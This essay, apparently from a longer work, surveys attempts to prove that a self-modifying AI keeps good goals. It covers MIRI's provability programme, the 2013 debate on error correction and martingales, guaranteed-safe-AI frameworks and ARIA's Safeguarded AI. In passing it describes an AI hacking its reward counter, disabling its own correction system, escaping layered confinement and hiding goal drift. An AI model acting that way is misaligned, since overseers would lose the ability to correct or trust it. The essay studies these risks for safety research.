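An AI could prove each rewrite safe separately, or its designers could try to cover the whole series with one argument by mathematical induction. They would prove two statements:

- The first version of the AI has the desired property.
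- Any version that has the property makes only changes that preserve it.

So every later version has the property too. The designers need a general argument like this because they could not examine the millionth version themselves. An earlier version would have designed it, perhaps on principles that no human understands. For the same reason, each version must be able to trust the reasoning of a more capable successor, and a result in logic called Löb's theorem makes that difficult.

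### The comparison with computer chips

Yudkowsky took the idea from the computer industry. His 2008 chapter mentions a chip with 155 million transistors that its makers cannot patch after selling it. Engineers therefore prove such designs correct, with people guiding the proof and a machine verifying it. A person could not reliably check ten billion steps, and the theorem-proving programs of the time could not find the proof alone, because the number of possibilities to search grew exponentially. Researchers worked this way with a theorem-proving program to verify AMD's division method.

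Yudkowsky hoped that an advanced AI could both choose the intermediate results, as a mathematician would, and verify each step mechanically. In the 2005 post he estimated that this would take deductive ability at least equal to a human mathematician's. His hope looks more reasonable now, because AI systems have written machine-checked proofs about real software such as zlib.

In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) responded to the objection that no general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do. He argued that engineers do not need such a method because they can choose designs they understand, which is how they build chips that reliably multiply. Similarly, a civil engineer can design one bridge that will hold a 30-ton vehicle without having a method for deciding whether any given structure would, and can add a safety margin instead of calculating the exact breaking point.

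Yudkowsky thought proof was feasible partly because an AI's first rewrites of itself would take place inside a computer, which behaves almost exactly as its designers intend. The comparison with chips holds to that extent, but a chip maker proves that a fixed design performs a well-defined operation such as division. A self-modifying AI would have to prove that its design stays friendly as it changes, and nobody has defined friendliness as clearly as division.

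### What the theorem was supposed to say

In his essay *Knowability of FAI* (FAI stands for friendly AI), Yudkowsky suggested proving roughly that if a chip's transistors behave as they should, the AI running on it will always try to be friendly. The theorem would cover events inside the computer, namely how the AI searches for actions and chooses among them, rather than whether the AI would have good effects on the world.

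To prove that an AI will "try to be friendly", researchers would need an exact definition of that phrase. The definition would have to cover how the AI learns about the world from experience, how it recognises the things its goals refer to, and how it compares possible actions. Even with a proof, Yudkowsky noted, cosmic rays could strike the transistors in just the wrong places and overwrite the program.

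Chess programs show why he aimed at the choice of actions. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not have predicted its moves, since a program limited to moves they could foresee would have played no better than they did. But they were justified in expecting the moves to lead towards winning positions. The chapter concludes that people will have to verify what a general AI is trying to do, because they cannot check its behaviour in every situation it might meet.

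A proof that an AI system always tries to help people is a weaker guarantee than friendliness itself. It would rule out one kind of disaster, in which the system skillfully pursues the wrong goal, but the system could still harm people if it were mistaken about the world.

### The four problems of 2005

Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, described friendliness as an invariant, meaning a property that stays true through every change. He wanted a proof that an AI which repeatedly improves itself would obey the invariant, and he divided the work into four problems:

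1. Define a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
2. Given an invariant from that class, design an AI that proves that it will follow it. The proof could be conditional, for instance on the assumption that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent.
3. Find a reliable way to translate a human intention into an invariant, and a formal way to check the translation.
4. Intend something good.

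Problems 1 and 2 are about keeping a goal stable, and solving them would not make the goal a good one. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that tries to maximise the reward it receives. Suppose somebody built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel". The programmers might think of that channel as a green button they press when pleased. The AI could instead redefine it as an internal counter and keep increasing the count. The counter would satisfy the formal definition, so the theorem would hold, but "you would have proved something unhelpful". Even if the AI kept the intended definition, it would try to secure its reward with no regard for human lives.

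Problem 3 was therefore central, and Yudkowsky said he was still trying to work it out. He wanted the AI to examine the whole process that created it, including the fallible reasoning of its programmers, and to report anything a person would call a mistake. For this check he was willing to accept "say, 90% probability", far below what he wanted for the behaviour of the code. The difference follows from the compounding argument, because a mistranslated intention is a single risk that belongs in q, while a fault in the rewriting process could recur at every change.

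Yudkowsky also wrote in the post that the designers should include the chance of transistor errors in their calculations and ensure that a single flipped bit could not destroy the system. He cited as a model *Nanosystems*, a book in which Eric Drexler designed tiny mechanical computers. According to Yudkowsky, Drexler combined atoms whose behaviour is partly random into a logic unit with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶⁴. If each rewrite were that safe, the total risk from a billion rewrites would be about 10⁻⁵⁵.

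Designers can greatly reduce the risk of corrupted goals by proving that the system survives any single error. Suppose that a rewrite takes a million operations, each of which goes wrong independently with probability 10⁻¹⁵. The chance of at least one error is about 10⁻⁹, so if any error could corrupt the goals, the total risk over a billion rewrites could be as high as 63 per cent. If the system provably survives any single error, only two or more errors in the same rewrite can do harm. The chance of that is about half the square of 10⁻⁹, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, which reduces the total risk over a billion rewrites to about one in two billion.

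In 2013 Yudkowsky said that combining reliable transistors with a proof about single errors was the only way he understood to reach extremely low failure rates. His case for proof therefore also relies on fault tolerance and on hardware errors being independent. The defective chips in Google's data centres would violate that assumption of independence.

### Proof as a necessary condition

In MIRI's 2013 article on provable security, Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, wrote that proofs can give more confidence than people would otherwise have, but never a 100 per cent guarantee. He rejected the common reading among critics that MIRI was promising an AI certain to be safe. He added that MIRI's staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" because people so often misunderstood them. MIRI also did not necessarily expect to verify a whole AI. One possibility was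 an AI built in layers, with proofs only about the top layer, which controls the rest.

The misunderstanding had some basis in Yudkowsky's own writing. Muehlhauser at first couldn't find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", but a reader later sent him several similar passages. In October 2008, for example, Yudkowsky wrote of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. That December he wrote that "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications" were the only way he could see to create a friendly AI.

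MIRI did claim that proof is necessary, though not sufficient. Muehlhauser's article says that if people do not prove a friendly AI correct, "it definitely won't work". That claim goes further than the compounding argument, which shows only that pn must be small.

Yudkowsky had another reason for insisting on a high standard. He thought that people who would settle for a 40 per cent chance of success never examined their designs closely enough to see that the real chance was about zero. Trying to prove something forces a researcher to state every assumption, which may expose a hidden flaw even if the proof never succeeds. This is a sensible reason to attempt a proof, but it does not show that a finished system needs one.

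### What became of the programme

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, raised a practical objection in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2008 post. Legg expected that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably finish too late to matter. Yudkowsky replied that the difficulty of the problem was a demand of nature, "which you cannot negotiate down". Another commenter argued that there was no point in being first to build a system that would turn out badly. Neither reply refutes Legg's forecast, which has so far proved right. Companies have built very capable AI systems by training them on data, and nobody has proved that any of them is friendly.

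MIRI once meant to do more than publish theorems. According to comments from December 2025 on *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, Yudkowsky said in a video posted in 2011 that his job was to work out how to build a friendly AI and then build it. MIRI's strategy was still under discussion in 2013, when Holden Karnofsky, who advised donors, asked in Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* whether MIRI should mainly be thinking about building its own friendly AI or producing research for everyone to use.

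One commenter in the 2025 discussion believed that MIRI changed its aim in about 2016, from an AI that would pursue humanity's good on its own authority to a more limited system. The limited system would be able to do enough science and engineering to stabilise the world while people solved the full problem. MIRI also kept its research confidential by default for four or five years. Another commenter wrote that MIRI then concluded the work would not succeed, and stopped. MIRI now seeks an international ban on AI development. These are recollections, and the commenters disagreed about how far MIRI had ever planned to build a powerful AI itself.

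A few researchers still work on the mathematics of which properties "tile". A property tiles if an agent that has it will never choose to modify itself in a way that removes it. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) note that earlier work on agents that must prove their actions acceptable ran into serious obstacles from Löb's theorem. They instead study agents that reason with probabilities and choose the action with the best expected result, and they sketch some basic conditions under which the properties of such agents tile. Abram Demski said in *Seeking collaborators*, a call for others to join the project, that nobody was funding his work on it.

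Yudkowsky no longer asks for proof. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns against building AI far more intelligent than people. The book's website has a page titled *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, and the answer given there is "No." According to the page, a proof that such an AI would be good is probably impossible even in principle, because people may be wrong about how the real world works. Its example is an attack called rowhammer. A circuit diagram may imply that a program cannot change a certain memory cell, but an attacker can change the cell's contents by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side, which disturbs the cell electrically.

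This is less of a reversal than it may seem, because Yudkowsky's theorem always assumed working hardware and never covered events in the outside world. His account of the danger has changed more. In the compounding argument, an AI starts with good goals and might lose them through a long series of small risks. According to the website, companies grow their systems by training, which produces drives only loosely related to what the developers intended. Disaster is therefore the default outcome rather than an unlikely accident. If that is right, q is already close to 1, and lowering p would only preserve the wrong goals.

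## The case that error correction is enough

Critics of the compounding argument thought people could keep a self-modifying AI safe without a proof, by catching and correcting its errors as they arose. Much of the debate took place in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum where Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers wrote.

### Safeguards in case the proof is wrong

In 2013, Fox and Sotala argued in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* that even a group with a proof of friendliness would need other safeguards. (SI was the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI.) The proof might contain a mistake. A working AI would also need shortcuts that the theory left out, so the proof would not cover the system people actually ran.

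Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much a possible mistake matters when the calculated risk is very low. Their example is a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. If A stands for "the argument is sound" and X for "the catastrophe happens", then:

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

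Suppose the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening if it is. The second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is a rather optimistic estimate of the chance of a flaw. They cite a study's estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

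"Probing the Improbable" divides an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. A proof checker removes almost all the risk of a mistake in the calculations, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the theory or the model is inadequate. If the theory and the model each have a 99 per cent chance of being adequate, and the calculations have a 95 per cent chance of being right, the whole argument has about a 93 per cent chance of being sound. Perfect calculations would raise that to 98 per cent.

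Safeguards help in the remaining 2 per cent of cases. If half of those cases would end in disaster, the total risk of disaster is 1 per cent, and safeguards that prevent four disasters in five would cut it to 0.2 per cent. This is a good argument for having both a proof and safeguards.

Fox and Sotala also argued that imperfect safety might be the better bet. They preferred a 40 per cent chance of 40 per cent safety to a 10 per cent chance of complete safety. Multiplying gives the imperfect method a 16 per cent chance of a good outcome, compared with 10 per cent for the perfect one. Yudkowsky replied that the 40 per cent was really close to zero. If the imperfect method is less than 25 per cent safe, the perfect one becomes the better bet. He advised people to pick a smaller problem that they could solve and know they had solved. That is sensible advice, but the 10 per cent chance of completing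 a proof was also a guess.

In the comments, somebody asked what the backup plan was if a proof turned out to be wrong. One commenter suggested many layers of security. People could confine the AI, set triggers to warn them when it did something dangerous, and give it goals cautious enough to leave the Earth alone. A critic answered that an AI much more intelligent than people would find a weakness that all the layers shared and no person had thought of. The supporter of layers called this "ascribing magical powers" to the AI. Three layers that each stop nine attempts in ten let through one attempt in 1,000 if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attempts get past all three. Neither side offered evidence about which case was more realistic.

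Yudkowsky accepted triggers as a fallback, because they might show people that an approach was unsafe early enough to give it up. He objected to developers who would fix whatever set off the trigger and then declare the AI back on track. A simple calculation supports his objection. Suppose that one design in ten is safe, and that a trigger catches 90 per cent of unsafe designs and never goes off for a safe one. A developer who tries one design, and gives up if the trigger goes off, has a 9 per cent chance of ending up with an unsafe AI. A developer who keeps trying new designs until one passes has a 47 per cent chance, because each unsafe design tried is another chance for the trigger to miss one.

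The trigger would also have to survive the AI's changes to itself. Yudkowsky noted that the AI would need to prefer being suspended and examined over continuing with its plans, and that giving an AI such goals was a hard open problem.

### Finding and fixing bugs

Another commenter disputed the compounding argument, saying that a small risk at each change need not build up to near-certain failure. If designers fail to solve a problem in the first version of an AI, they or the AI might solve it in the fourth or the tenth, so nobody should assume that a bug will last through a billion changes. The commenter did not claim that success was certain.

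A simple model shows how much correction can achieve. Suppose each change to an AI corrupts sound goals with probability p and restores corrupt goals with probability r. In the long run, the goals are corrupt for a fraction p/(p + r) of the time. If p is one in a million and r is one in ten, that fraction is about one in 100,000. If r is zero, the goals eventually become corrupt and stay that way. Von Neumann's circuits also kept making errors, but voting held the error rate steady.

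Over a billion changes, this AI would still go wrong about 1,000 times, each time for about ten changes. A brief error in a memory chip may do no harm, but an AI with bad goals could use the time to disable the system that corrects it. If it succeeded one time in 1,000, the chance of at least one success would be about 63 per cent. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, correction could fail only once in every 100,000 times the AI went wrong. That standard is demanding but much easier to meet than one failure in 100 billion changes.

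An AI may fail to correct a bug that affects its judgement of bugs. One reply pointed out that such an AI could mistake faults for improvements and introduce more of them.

Correction also needs a fixed target. A memory circuit can restore a flipped bit because the check bits carry information about the original word. One participant accepted that an AI's random mistakes might cancel out, leaving it a competent planner, but argued that nothing similar would draw it towards one particular goal. Learning what its designers had intended would not help either, because the AI could know this as a fact, like the mass of the Moon, without wanting to act on it.

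The critic answered that complex organisations such as Google and hedge funds already change themselves while trying to preserve what they value. Companies manage this to some extent, but owners, customers and courts hold them to account. An AI's developers could hold it to account too if they kept earlier versions, could recognise bad goals, and could replace the AI even if it resisted. Under those conditions, error correction can answer the compounding argument.

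### What a clean record shows

A further objection was that flawed changes cannot be independent, because they come from a flaw in the AI's design that affects all of them. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an AI has a flaw that corrupts one change in a million. Over a billion changes, the risk of failure is 10 per cent, because there is a 90 per cent chance that the AI has no flaw. The compounding formula would make failure look almost certain, because it would treat the changes as independent and apply the average risk at the first change, one in ten million, to each of them.

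Yudkowsky's wording allowed for this. He worried about a "conditionally independent" chance of failure, one that remains at each change even after accounting for whatever the changes have in common. In the example, this is the one-in-a-million risk an AI with the flaw faces at every change.

If flaws are shared, a series of successful changes is some evidence that the AI has no flaw. The strength of this evidence depends on how often the flaw would cause trouble. If people start out thinking that a flaw is as likely as not, Bayes' rule gives the following results:

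| Chance that the flaw corrupts a given change | Probability of a flaw after 10 clean changes | Probability of a flaw after 1,000 clean changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 26% | almost 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | just under 50% | 27% |
| 1 in a million | just under 50% | just under 50% |

A flaw that corrupts one in every million changes to an AI would almost certainly corrupt at least one change in a billion, but 1,000 uncorrupted changes are very little evidence that the flaw is absent. The evidence is even weaker if people cannot tell whether a change was corrupted, because an AI whose goals have shifted may behave exactly as before until it meets a situation where the old and new goals would lead to different actions.

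### Risks that shrink

The total risk stays below a fixed limit if the risk per change falls tenfold each time, but halving is also enough. Number the changes i = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let the risk at change i be pᵢ = 0.01 × 2⁻ⁱ. The first change then carries a risk of 1 per cent, the next 0.5 per cent, the next 0.25 per cent, and so on. Call the sum of all these risks S:

S = 0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + …

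Halving every term gives the same series without its first term, so S/2 = S − 0.01, and S = 0.02. The chance of at least one failure cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances, so the total risk is at most 2 per cent. (If the failures are independent, it is about 1.99 per cent.)

In practice, it may be enough for the risk per change to fall more slowly. If the risk at change i is 0.01/i, starting from i = 1, the sum of the risks has no upper limit, and an AI that kept changing forever would be certain to fail. But after a billion changes, the total risk of failure would be only about 19 per cent.

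One critic expected a self-improving AI's goals to become more stable over time, much as China's economy stagnated for a long time and later came much closer to steady growth. A more capable AI could check its changes more carefully, but it would do so only if it thought the extra effort worthwhile, so the risk might not keep falling. Another commenter imagined an AI that accepted a risk of 10⁻¹⁰ at every change to save computing power. If the risk halved with each change from 1 per cent until it reached that level and then stayed there, the total risk would be about 11 per cent after a billion changes and 64 per cent after ten billion.

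Testing alone could not confirm that the risk kept halving. At i = 20, the risk would have to be slightly below one in 100 million, and a tester would need more than 300 million trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident of that. Somebody would need a theory of why the risk falls, and that theory might be wrong.

### The martingale proposal

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, suggested using martingales instead of logic. A martingale is a randomly changing quantity whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example. He proposed that each step towards failure should be balanced, in probability, by a step away from it.

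Benja Fallenstein restated the proposal with a story about a civilisation that wants to survive forever and controls some share of the universe's resources. For an AI, a measure of quality, X, replaces the share of resources. X lies between 0 and 1, and a catastrophe happens when X reaches 0, after which it stays at 0. Let X₀ be its starting value and Xₙ its value after n changes. The condition is that, given everything known at the time, the expected value of X after the next change is never lower than its present value. The argument then has four steps:

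1. Since X never falls in expectation, the average of Xₙ over all possible histories is at least X₀.
2. In every history with a catastrophe by change n, Xₙ is 0. In every other history it is at most 1. So the average of Xₙ is no greater than the probability that there has been no catastrophe by change n.
3. From steps 1 and 2, the probability of no catastrophe by change n is at least X₀.
4. This is true for every n, so the probability that there is never a catastrophe is at least X₀.

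An AI that started with X₀ = 0.99 would have at most a 1 per cent chance of ever failing, even if many individual changes made it worse. (Strictly, a quantity that never falls in expectation is a submartingale. If 1 stands for failure and 0 for success, the measure must never rise in expectation, and it is a supermartingale.)

*Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Giacobbe and Roy, 2025) gives an example of how this can work. A counter goes up by one with probability 0.51 and down by one with probability 0.49, and it stops if it reaches 0. From a starting value of x, the chance that it ever reaches 0 is (49/51)ˣ. In the paper, 0 is the desired result, but it could also stand for a catastrophe, with the counter as a safety margin. A margin that starts at 10 then has a 67 per cent chance of running out, and one that starts at 100 has a 1.8 per cent chance. Nearly half of all steps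 reduce the margin, however long the counter runs, but the total risk from a large starting margin stays low because the margin tends to grow. The chance of never running out, 1 − (49/51)ˣ, meets Fallenstein's condition exactly.

The result depends on that slight upward tendency. If the true probabilities were 0.505 and 0.495, a margin of 100 would have about a 14 per cent chance of running out. If the probabilities were equal, the margin would be certain to run out eventually. It would also be certain to run out if it had a fixed upper limit, because a long enough series of downward steps would eventually occur.

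Many real machines have such a ceiling. Steinhardt and Tedrake, in *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2011), studied robots whose control systems keep returning them towards a balanced position while random disturbances keep pushing them away. They note that no supermartingale exists for such a system unless the noise vanishes near the balanced position. They therefore use a measure of danger, B, that may rise in expectation by a small amount c at each step. If B starts at b and failure means that B reaches B₀, the chance of failure within n steps is at most (b + cn)/B₀.

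This bound grows with n, so it is useful only for a limited period. One example is a pendulum that must stay within 30 degrees of upright for an hour, or 360,000 steps. The example uses a measure that grows exponentially as the pendulum leans further, so B₀ is huge compared with the rises in the measure near upright. Error correction can therefore keep a noisy machine safe for a very long time, provided the control system is strong enough to bring it back from most disturbances.

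Fallenstein doubted that martingales solved the problem, because the proposal seemed mostly to restate the goal, a positive chance of never failing, without explaining how to achieve it. A proof by Abate and colleagues makes this objection more precise. For any region of safe states, the chance of ever leaving it, calculated from each possible state, is always a supermartingale measure. Every safe system therefore has such a measure, so saying that one exists adds nothing. The difficulty is finding a measure that people can check one step at a time, without already knowing the long-run risk. Abate and colleagues have a program that finds such measures for some systems with infinitely many states, but it needs a mathematical description of how likely each next state is, which nobody has for an AI that redesigns itself.

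Steinhardt agreed that martingales might "just" rephrase the problem, but thought the new phrasing useful because it suggests how an AI should choose its actions. The AI could take a risk only if it expected to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Its designers would write a function that combined the danger to humanity with the AI's knowledge of the world and of what people want, then forbid any action that raised its expected value. This is more concrete than the goal alone, but nobody in the discussion wrote down such a function.

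Another participant asked where the statistical guarantees would come from. The participant argued that guarantees based on testing would depend on later cases resembling the tested ones, so every change of context would break them. Steinhardt referred the questioner to Fallenstein's explanation and his own reply. A further comment was that not all statistical tests rely on that assumption. Martingales do not, because their condition allows the odds at each step to depend on everything that has happened before.

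But somebody still has to estimate those odds correctly in situations nobody has met before. Steinhardt's rule relies on well-calibrated probabilities, meaning events given a 90 per cent chance happen about 90 per cent of the time. Suppose the estimates are slightly too optimistic, so that X falls by an average of δ at each change. Step 1 then shows only that the average of Xₙ is at least X₀ − nδ. With X₀ = 0.99 and δ = 10⁻⁹, this lower limit is below zero by the billionth change, so it guarantees nothing. A martingale can tolerate large random errors, but a tiny consistent error can ruin the guarantee unless the AI has some surplus to offset it, as the counter does when its true odds are 0.505 instead of 0.51.

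### How many changes are there?

All these totals depend on the number of changes, which may be far below a billion. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code added to Anthropic's production codebase as of May 2026, up from a few per cent in February 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

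If each new model counts as one change, a company that released ten models a year would make 100 changes in a decade. To keep the total risk at 1 per cent, the risk per model could be no more than about one in 10,000, a limit ten million times less strict than the one for a billion changes. A tester could support that figure with about 30,000 trials of each model without a failure, if the trials resembled real use closely enough.

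Code changes are far more numerous, but most do not affect a model's goals, and engineers can reverse a change if they notice that it does harm. Training involves even more changes, since a training run may adjust a model's weights hundreds of thousands of times. One participant in the 2013 debate observed that almost any kind of learning is self-modification, so AI systems were already modifying themselves constantly. But in ordinary training the model does not choose the adjustments. The same training signal guides all of them, so a later adjustment can undo an earlier random error, while a mistake in the signal affects the whole run. The compounding formula describes this process badly because it assumes a separate and permanent risk at each step.

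Even a few changes can carry a high total risk. If each new model has a 5 per cent chance of acquiring bad goals that nobody notices or corrects, the total risk over ten models is about 40 per cent. A new model may also differ from the last one far more than a program differs after a small edit, so there is little reason to assume the risk per model is tiny.

The number of changes could also rise. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's prediction that AI systems may soon be able to build more capable successors on their own. Each new version of Claude could then come from the previous one "without human involvement". New versions might appear much faster, and developers would no longer be able to compare each model with its predecessor and reject it, as they can now.

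## Whether safe behaviour can be written down as something to prove

Someone has to state what counts as a good successor, whether developers are rejecting bad ones or an AI is proving that one is good. Nobody has defined friendliness as exactly as engineers have defined division for computer hardware.

Yudkowsky's reward-maximising AI satisfied its theorem by redefining its "reward channel" as an internal counter, instead of the button its programmers press when pleased. This helped it maximise reward, because a counter is easier to increase than people are to please. The lift has a similar gap between what its sensor reads and whether its door is closed, but widening that gap would not help its controller do its job. The better the AI is at its task, the less anyone can rely on the premise that the formal term refers to what the programmers intended.

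Yudkowsky did not want to rely on "an uncomputed hope that my keystrokes match my dreams" when starting such a system. In his plan, the AI would check its programmers' reasoning, and then the method of checking. But each check needs a criterion for what counts as a mistake, and people could also state that criterion wrongly.

In an article for MIRI, Muehlhauser argues that friendliness is much harder to specify than security or ordinary safety because specifying it takes a good deal of philosophy, and people are "notoriously bad at philosophy".

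Dalrymple and colleagues show the difficulty with a much smaller goal, a chatbot that never gives harmful advice. If the specification is that no advice ever leads to harm, engineers would need a very detailed world model to prove it, because the effect of advice depends on many facts about the person who follows it. If the specification is that the chatbot never gives advice it believes to be harmful, they would need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. In both cases "harm" is vague, and people disagree about borderline cases.

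Engineers could instead use a stand-in that is easier to measure, such as user complaints. Complaints may track harm fairly well in ordinary use, but a chatbot optimised to reduce them might do so by persuading people not to complain. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Engineers also cannot simply learn the specification from what people do. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most kinds of data fit several different goals, even with unlimited data. For example, a person's choices between guaranteed outcomes show which one they prefer but not by how much, so engineers cannot tell from them what risks the person would accept.

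### Limits on what an AI can do

Tegmark and Omohundro leave the AI's goals out of the specification. In *Provably safe systems* they argue that an AI's computations endanger people only when they lead to harmful actions, so people should prove limits on the actions and have trusted machines enforce them. The procedure has five steps:

1. People write a specification, with an AI helping them to notice what they have left out.
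2. An AI that nobody has to trust writes a program to meet the specification.
3. The AI also writes a formal proof that the program meets it.
4. A proof checker that no AI wrote tests the proof.
5. If the proof passes, the hardware runs the program. Otherwise the hardware refuses.

The procedure relies on proofs being much harder to find than to check. Finding a proof may require a very capable AI, but the checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python, which a person can read. No AI, however clever or hostile, can get a false theorem past a correct checker.

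In a 1998 thesis, George Necula proposed "proof-carrying code", meaning programs that come with their own proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical machines, proposing that secure hardware inside a drone or a laboratory machine check a proof before the machine acts.

Their main example is a terrorist group that uses AI to design a deadly virus, has a laboratory make it, and spreads it with drones. Every machine involved would require a proof of safety before operating. Without one, the design program would not release the virus's DNA sequence, the DNA synthesiser would not make it, and the drones would not fly. The processors would not run an uncertified AI either. The attack would fail if any one of these barriers held.

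However, the machines would need very different specifications. A rule that a drone must stay out of an area involves little more than the drone's position, while a rule that a molecule must be safe for people involves much of medicine. Engineers who limit an AI's actions don't have to define what it should want, but they may still have to define harm. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that the highest-level rules, which would govern all the others, might encode basic human values. That would bring back the problem of specifying friendliness.

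They recommend starting with easier cases, such as a computer that nobody can enter without valid credentials. A system can meet even this specification without being secure. They mention that for 15 years the code meant to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was 00000000. A launch system with that code could satisfy a theorem that nobody can launch a missile without the code.

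A formal description of hardware can also omit something physical. Tegmark and Omohundro cite an attack that uses a capacitor hidden in a chip. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, until the attacker can gain access. A proof about the chip's intended logic gates would not cover this attack, because the capacitor is not in the design. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that detect tampering and erase their secret keys, with proofs that the detection works against every physically possible attack. In 2023, they listed this as a problem for other researchers to solve.

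Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every situation the axioms allow has a proof from those axioms. They conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find.

This argument leaves out that a missing proof shows only that the description permits a failure, not that the machine does. Without premise 2, that the sensor reads closed only when the door is closed, nobody can prove that the lift never moves with its door open. By the completeness theorem, premise 1 is then consistent with the lift moving while its door is open. But the real lift may have a good sensor. An engineer who expects an attack still has reason to worry, since an attacker will look for exactly the failures that the description permits.

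### World models, specifications and verifiers

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, proposed a broader framework in 2024 called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts: a world model, a specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
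|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for limited properties | A complete account of what people might want in every context |
| Verifier | No quantitative guarantee | Automated tests that look inside the system for likely failures | A sound limit on the chance of failure, with a proof short enough for people to read |

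The highest level of specification is close to a definition of friendliness, but the framework does not require that level. In one example, a self-driving car's specification is a ranked list of rules, and its world model covers other vehicles, pedestrians, the weather and the road. While the car drives, a monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they fail, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of essential rules.

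A monitor can turn a false assumption into a manageable fault only if it detects that the assumption is false. At Warsaw, the aircraft's software used wheel rotation to determine whether the aircraft was on the runway. A monitor that also relied on wheel rotation would have missed the problem.

Nobody can write an accurate model of human behaviour that people can also read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and proving that the system is safe in every case. A longer list makes the guarantee safer but limits what the system can do. Suppose a car reacts instantly and brakes at 7 metres per second squared, so that it needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If the model allows for a pedestrian stepping out one metre ahead, the car can never go faster than about 13 km/h near people. An engineer who wants a faster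 car must assume that pedestrians will not step out that close, even though some will.

Some critics say the world is too complex to model adequately. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies. Engineers can include their uncertainty in the model, which weakens the guarantee accordingly. Every other approach to safety also depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. And if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible.

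The last reply is weaker than it seems, because an AI could do harm with a model just good enough to find one plan that works, while a proof of safety must rule out every harmful plan. The AI's model could also consist of numbers that no person could audit.

Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that even a perfect account of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical laws alone, so researchers would have to infer those facts from data.

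In this framework, "guarantee" covers a formal proof, a proven limit on the probability of failure and, when neither is available, an estimate of such a limit that would become accurate with enough computing. As an example of progress, Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a better theory of engineering later cut the rate to below 0.4 per cent per decade. This improvement is good evidence for mathematical models but weaker evidence for formal proof, because bridge builders achieved it with calculations and safety margins.

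### The British programme

The British agency ARIA has made the largest public attempt to put these ideas into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme of that name began in 2024. It aims to show that advanced AI can do useful work under mathematical guarantees in settings such as energy grids, and so help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", a system that lets through only what it can verify.

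Dalrymple, the first director, never promised a proof of friendliness. According to the document that set out the research area, formally verifying a fully general AI "may be impossible". The plan was to use such an AI to write first specifications for particular tasks and then solutions that people could certify.

The programme has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled a strand that would have trained specialised AI systems to write the models and proofs. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than expected, so AI systems would probably gain the necessary skills without the agency's help. The £18 million for that strand went to software tools for modelling and proof.

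ARIA then dropped a planned round of funding for AI that controls physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. The original plan was based on the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which ARIA now considers false. Around the same time, Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, became its director, and Dalrymple became an adviser.

In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems. An earlier American programme had shown that verified software could work on a small scale. Its verified components, including an operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them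 a helicopter with people on board. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

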